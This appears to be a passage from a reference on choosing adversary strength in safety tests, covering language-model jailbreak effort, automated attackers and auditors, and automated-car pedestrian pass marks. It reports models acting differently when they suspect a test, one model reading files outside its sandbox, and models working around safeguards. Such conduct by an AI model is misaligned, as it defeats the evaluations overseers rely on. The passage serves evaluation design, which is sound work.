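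### Expert hours and computing budgets

The time an expert needs to break a model is a matter of degree, so it can distinguish between models even if all of them eventually fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government explains that this effort was the time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

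In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The time varied across developers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about 5 hours for others. It also depended heavily on the request, with about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single time for a whole model would hide the request types where it is weakest.

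The time to a first success varies a great deal by chance. If successes come at random at a constant rate and testers time one search per model, the times for two equally robust models will differ by a factor of ten or more in about 18% of comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5%. To detect smaller differences, testers have to repeat the search with several experts who each start without knowing what the others found.

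If the experts find nothing, the tester learns only that the model can withstand that much effort from those people. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Fable 5.1 alone produced no working attack, but four sessions produced one with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. A tester could check this by giving the second model the same tasks without Fable 5.1.

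Computing budgets can also keep a test from saturating. In its capability tests, the UK AI Security Institute limited the model under test to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate how long a task they could handle. The cap keeps models comparable but understates what they can do. In another experiment, the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens.

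### Simulated users and automated auditors

Many failures develop over a conversation, so testers also use language models to play the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user gradually tries to steer the model towards a harmful result. In conversations about elections, five Claude models responded appropriately 88% to 93% of the time, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points, so the scores were too close to rank the models.

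Another of its tests gives an attacking model 400 calls to the protected model. The attacker is told when a safeguard blocks it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check confirms whether the attacker reached its goal, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the conversation looks. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test.

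Simulated people can also be too easy to influence. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run political influence campaigns on a simulated social network, with Claude models playing the people it targeted. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because success with simulated people may not carry over to real ones.

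An automated auditor is a language model that puts the tested model into many different situations, converses with it and looks for misconduct such as lying or ignoring instructions. Anthropic's wider assessment of Mythos 5.1 produced tens of thousands of transcripts, of which its staff read hundreds. Anthropic says its audit still has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. An outside partner, rather than the internal tests, discovered that the model had read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Producing more transcripts would not reveal misconduct in situations that the auditor never creates.

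### When the model suspects a test

An auditor that looks only for misconduct has much the same incentive as the unlimited pedestrian. It can keep adding pressure until the model misbehaves, for example by combining an extreme threat, an impossible deadline and a password left in plain view. Each addition makes the situation less believable. A model that recognizes the situation as staged may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Either way, the test no longer measures how the model would behave in use.

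This problem is growing. cheema's (2026) post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* discusses the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this belief had shaped a specific choice, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the belief changed the model's behaviour.

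The missing estimate could matter a lot. Suppose an auditor finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behavior in 43% of them. If suspicion prevented all misconduct in those transcripts, and they were otherwise like the rest, the rate without suspicion would be 2/0.57, or 3.5%. If those transcripts also contained the most tempting situations, the rate could be as high as 45% (the 2% observed plus the full 43%).

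Test designers try to make scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Dziemian and colleagues built coding scenarios from real software projects and real transcripts, and chose harmful actions related to the task the model was already doing. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a test. In its audits, Anthropic avoids reusing the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios from training, since a model might recognise them. It also monitors real use inside the company, where it found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

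A tester can measure the effect of suspicion directly by running each scenario in two versions, one with an obvious sign that it is a test and one made as realistic as possible. Readings of the model's internal activity can show whether the realistic version arouses less suspicion. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a 2% misconduct rate from a 3.5% rate takes about 1,900 transcripts of each version, which is feasible for an automated auditor that produces tens of thousands.

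## Setting the strength a design must withstand

A failure curve shows how often a design fails against opponents of each strength, but not how strong an opponent the design must withstand before anyone may use it. A tester or regulator has to choose that strength, and the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

### Finding faults, ranking designs and approving them

An engineer who wants to find faults needs an agent that can defeat the current design but leaves it some way to avoid failing, so that each failure shows something to repair. The agent must get stronger as the design improves. A tester who wants to rank designs needs a strength at which the designs get different results. A regulator deciding whether to approve a design needs a strength based on what the design will meet in service.

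In the pedestrian example, the three purposes lead to different step-out distances:

| Purpose | Step-out distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in controller A | 9.0–11.2 m | A hits the pedestrian, but immediate full braking would prevent it |
| Rank A against C | 11.2–14.5 m | A stops in time and C does not |
| Compare each controller with the 0.75 s reference driver | 17.3 m | The reference driver needs this distance to stop |

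At 17.3 m, A and C both pass and B fails. That distance is useless for ranking A against C, but it can still be a good pass mark, because a regulator only needs to know whether each design is good enough and should pass every design that is.

The strength that best separates two designs can be far too lenient as a pass mark. For example, if two slow controllers need 30 m and 40 m to stop, a step-out at 35 m separates them perfectly. But the better one still takes 1.9 s to react and is much worse than the reference driver.

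The best strength for comparing designs can also be too harsh for approving them. In the earlier example of two designs with half-failure points of 4 and 5, that strength was 4.5, where even the better design failed 27% of its runs. A regulator who allowed few failures at 4.5 would reject both designs, even if opponents that strong almost never occur in service.

A pass mark therefore needs an allowed failure rate as well as a strength. Suppose the regulator allows those two designs to fail at most 1% of runs at strength 2, where their true rates are 1.8% and 0.25%. A design that survives 299 runs without a failure meets the limit with 95% confidence, but the better design has only a 48% chance of surviving them all. Allowing up to two failures in 628 runs gives the same confidence, and the better design then passes about 80% of the time and the weaker one about 0.1%. By comparison, ranking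 the same two designs at strength 4.5 took about 15 runs each.

The allowed rate should reflect how much harm people will accept. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. An adversarial test alone can't check such a limit, because the death rate also depends on how often each situation occurs on the road.

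### The objection that attackers accept no limits

A serious objection to any limit on the test agent is that a malicious attacker will not stay within it, so a design can pass the test and still be easy to break. Publishing the limit may even help the attacker, who can start looking for weaknesses just outside it. On this view, if every design fails against an unlimited opponent, the tester should report that instead of weakening the opponent until some designs pass.

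The usual reply is that even when every design can be broken, some can take more effort to break than others. Attempt budgets and expert hours measure that effort for language models. An attacker with little to gain may give up on a model that takes 7 hours to break, but not on one that takes 10 minutes.

This reply is a good one when attackers have limited resources and each attack costs them roughly the same effort. It fails in several other cases:

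- **The attack costs almost nothing.** Stepping out 2 m in front of a car takes no skill or money, and it defeats controllers A, B and C alike.
- **Attackers can reuse or share the attack.** If one person spends 7 hours finding a method and 1,000 people use it, the cost is about 25 seconds each.
- **Many people try independently.** If successes come at a constant rate and take 7 hours on average, about 13% of attackers succeed within the first hour.
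- **One success would be catastrophic.** A higher cost is then little comfort if some attackers can afford it.

The measured cost is also only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, because someone else may later find an easier method. So the objection is right that a pass doesn't make a design secure. But using an unlimited agent for every purpose would leave a regulator unable to tell a careful design from a careless one. The regulator can instead state which attackers the design must withstand and make someone else responsible for the rest.

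### The design basis threat in nuclear security

In nuclear security, a government specifies a *design basis threat*, the attacker that a site's protection has to defeat, because no private guard force could defeat an invading army. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) defines this threat by the characteristics of the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The operator designs the protection against that attacker, and the authorities evaluate it against the same one.

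The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 rule described well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. It also covered vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The commission kept some details secret, such as the number of attackers. A separate rule excused plants from defending against an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign state. The commission left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal agencies.

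The level is supposed to come from evidence about attackers, not from what existing sites can withstand. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. In a 2006 report on nuclear power plants, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the commission's staff for seeking the industry's views before finishing their threat assessment. This made it look as though the staff had changed the threat to suit what the industry thought it could defend against.

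A developer could write a similar statement for a language model. It might require the model to withstand one skilled person with 40 hours, 10,000 attempts and no access to the model's internal parameters. The statement would also have to name who deals with stronger attackers, such as a team that monitors accounts for repeated attacks.

### What other road users may reasonably be expected to do

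Road-vehicle standards set the level by what a driver should expect of ordinary road users, since they are not attackers. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering association that wrote one such standard, uses an example close to the one in this reference. It considers whether a driver approaching a pedestrian should expect the pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment.

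If the answer were always yes, cars could hardly move in a city. To stop within 2 m, controller A would have to drive at less than 15 km/h. The standard, IEEE 2846, instead defines a minimum set of assumptions about the *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour of other road users, which developers have to consider when they build an automated car's safety models.

The developer still needs numbers, such as how fast a pedestrian might step out. A companion document from IEEE (2024) describes how to choose these values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes and validate the choice. IEEE cautions that following it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The standard gives testers a common list of assumptions to state, but testers who follow the standard can still choose different strengths.

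Regulators often pair "foreseeable" with "preventable". *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the aim of new UN rules as preventing deaths and injuries that are both. In a test, foreseeability limits what the test agent may do, and preventability limits which failures count against the design.

A child who runs out from behind a parked van 5 m ahead is foreseeable. At 40 km/h, no controller in the pedestrian example could prevent the collision by braking, but a car that had slowed to 25 km/h before reaching the van could stop in time with controller A. A tester who judges preventability only from the moment the child appears therefore excuses a car that was driving too fast. The European regulation requires automated cars to anticipate such risks, including from pedestrians hidden from view, so the tester should start the replay early enough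 for a careful driver to slow down.

### A numerical pass mark in European law

The European Commission turns these ideas into numbers. An automated car has to avoid a pedestrian who starts to cross if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the car's speed, β is its maximum braking of 6 m/s², ρ is a delay of 0.1 s before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 s the brakes take to reach full force. At 40 km/h this gives 1.18 s, or about 13.1 m.

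If each controller starts to react only when the pedestrian enters the lane, A stops in 11.2 m and passes, while B, C and the 0.75 s reference driver fail. However, the requirement applies only if the pedestrian was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. If B recognised the danger as soon as the pedestrian became visible, it would have only 0.28 s of its reaction time left at the moment of entry, so it would stop in about 12.1 m and pass. A statement of strength therefore has to include how much warning the design gets, as well as the distance.

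For pedestrians who step out from behind an obstruction, the same regulation requires the car to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact, but it sets no minimum distance at which the pedestrian can appear. At 40 km/h, even a car that brakes at 0.7 g without delay needs 6.7 m to lose that much speed, so a test agent free to choose the distance could make every car fail. The regulation suggests using Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance, and a test based on them would need to set the distance.

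The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further for cars that park themselves, requiring them to avoid every collision with road users who cut in or cross, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Braking to a stop from 30 km/h at 0.7 g takes about 5 m, so this requirement is also impossible to meet if there is no limit on how a pedestrian can move. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests and has to set that limit too.

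### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's new rules contain less detail about strength. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), countries established a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. They also voted for a parallel regulation, number 185, under an older agreement that lets countries recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth do. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) quotes a UN official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

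Both sets of rules keep the competent and careful human driver as their benchmark, but the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

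Manufacturers may therefore have considerable freedom to choose the reference driver. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they apply the idea of a competent driver, with no single approach presumed better. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

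This freedom could decide a result, since controller B's failures would no longer count against it if the reference driver were slightly slower. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, made a related criticism of the draft in comments to the US road safety regulator. It argued that a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria, and that safety cases need independent assessment so that manufacturers don't approve themselves.

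Flexible rules have an advantage because a fixed list of tests can't cover every situation an automated car will meet. A regulator could keep the rules flexible and still require each manufacturer to state the reference driver's response time, braking and speed before testing starts.

### Choosing the strength after seeing the results

A developer who has seen the failure curves can often find a strength that favours one design. In the earlier example of crossing curves, the developers of D and E could each pick a strength that favours their own design, publish a true result and claim to have won.

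A developer's own design can also look better at some strengths by chance, even if it is no better than the alternative. If the developer compares two equally good designs at five strengths, using independent runs and the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, there is about a 12% chance that at least one comparison will show a significant advantage for the developer's own design.

The remedy is to set the terms of the test in a dated document before the main runs. The document should state the test agent's strength and version, the allowed failure rate, what counts as a failure, and the number of runs. Pilot runs can still inform the choice of strength, as long as they don't count towards the result. Publishing the whole failure curve lets readers see whether the chosen strength was unusual.

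Sometimes a tester has a good reason to depart from a standard level. The European Commission allows manufacturers to use values other than those in its regulation, but they must document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service.

### Tuning a design to one test agent

Developers who test repeatedly against the same agent may learn to handle its behavior rather than make the design safer. The remedy is a held-out agent that works differently and that they never see. A regulator or outside laboratory can keep it and run it only for the final test.

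A worse result against the held-out agent doesn't prove that the developers tuned their design, since the held-out agent may simply be stronger. Testing an older version of the design as well helps to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the results are:

| Version | Fails against known agent | Fails against held-out agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 15% | 22% |
| Newer | 5% | 20% |

The held-out agent was already harder for the older version. But the newer version improved by 10 points against the known agent and only 2 points against the held-out one, which suggests that much of the improvement is specific to the known agent.

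A held-out agent also becomes less useful as developers learn about it from each detailed result, so the laboratory should limit what it reports and replace the agent from time to time. It can give retired agents to developers to help them find faults.

### When designs outgrow the level

As designs improve, they may all pass at a strength that once separated them. A test meant to rank them no longer can, so the tester should raise the strength. But if the test is for approval, the regulator may have wanted every design to pass. If pedestrians behave as before and the public accepts the same risk, better cars alone are no reason to change the pass mark.

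A regulator may still raise the level because better technology has made more collisions preventable, but it should announce this as a decision about how much safety to require. The level can also become too low if opponents change, for example when people attacking language models get better tools.

Regular reviews can catch both kinds of change. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a UN group on automatic emergency braking reviewed accident data and the performance of current systems in November 2026, and agreed to prioritize night-time tests with pedestrians. The new requirements should enter into force in September 2028, with transitional periods running to 2030 or 2031. Because changes take this long, a regulator has to begin a review well before the old level stops being useful.

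Evidence from vehicles in service can show when a review is due. UN News notes that the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their systems perform after deployment. If real collisions involve behaviour that the test agent never produced, the agent's limits are probably too tight. When the level changes, the tester should run a few designs at both the old and the new level so that readers can compare results from before and after the change.

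### A reporting checklist

A published result should let a reader work out how strong the opponent was and whether another reasonable choice would have changed the verdict. For the pedestrian example, a report on controllers A, C and B could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether each controller matches a 0.75 s reference driver |
| Pass mark, fixed before testing | No collision when the pedestrian steps out at 17.3 m or more |
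| Scale and range of strength | Step-out distance, spread evenly from 40 m (weakest) to 0 m (strongest) |
| Fixed conditions | 40 km/h, braking at 0.7 g, no swerving, no warning, pedestrian stands still |
| All failures | A 28%, C 36%, B 50% |
| Share of failures the reference driver could not avoid | A 100%, C 100%, B 86% |
| Share of failures immediate full braking could not avoid | A 80%, C 62%, B 45% |
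| Result near the strong end (2 m) | All three hit the pedestrian at 11.1 m/s |
| Result at the weak end (40 m) | All three stop, with 28.8 m (A), 25.5 m (C) and 19.9 m (B) to spare |
| Consistency of the scale | No reversals, since a shorter distance is never easier here |
| Training effort | None, because no trained agent chose the distances |
| Held-out agent | None |
| Verdict | A and C pass, B fails |

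If a trained agent had chosen the distances, the report would also need to give the number of training runs, the number of random seeds and whether the failure rate was still rising when training stopped. The entry for the held-out agent shows a gap in this test, and adding a pedestrian who keeps walking could help to fill it. Readers can also use the table to apply a different pass mark. At the European threshold of 13.1 m, with no warning before the pedestrian steps out, C would fail as well.
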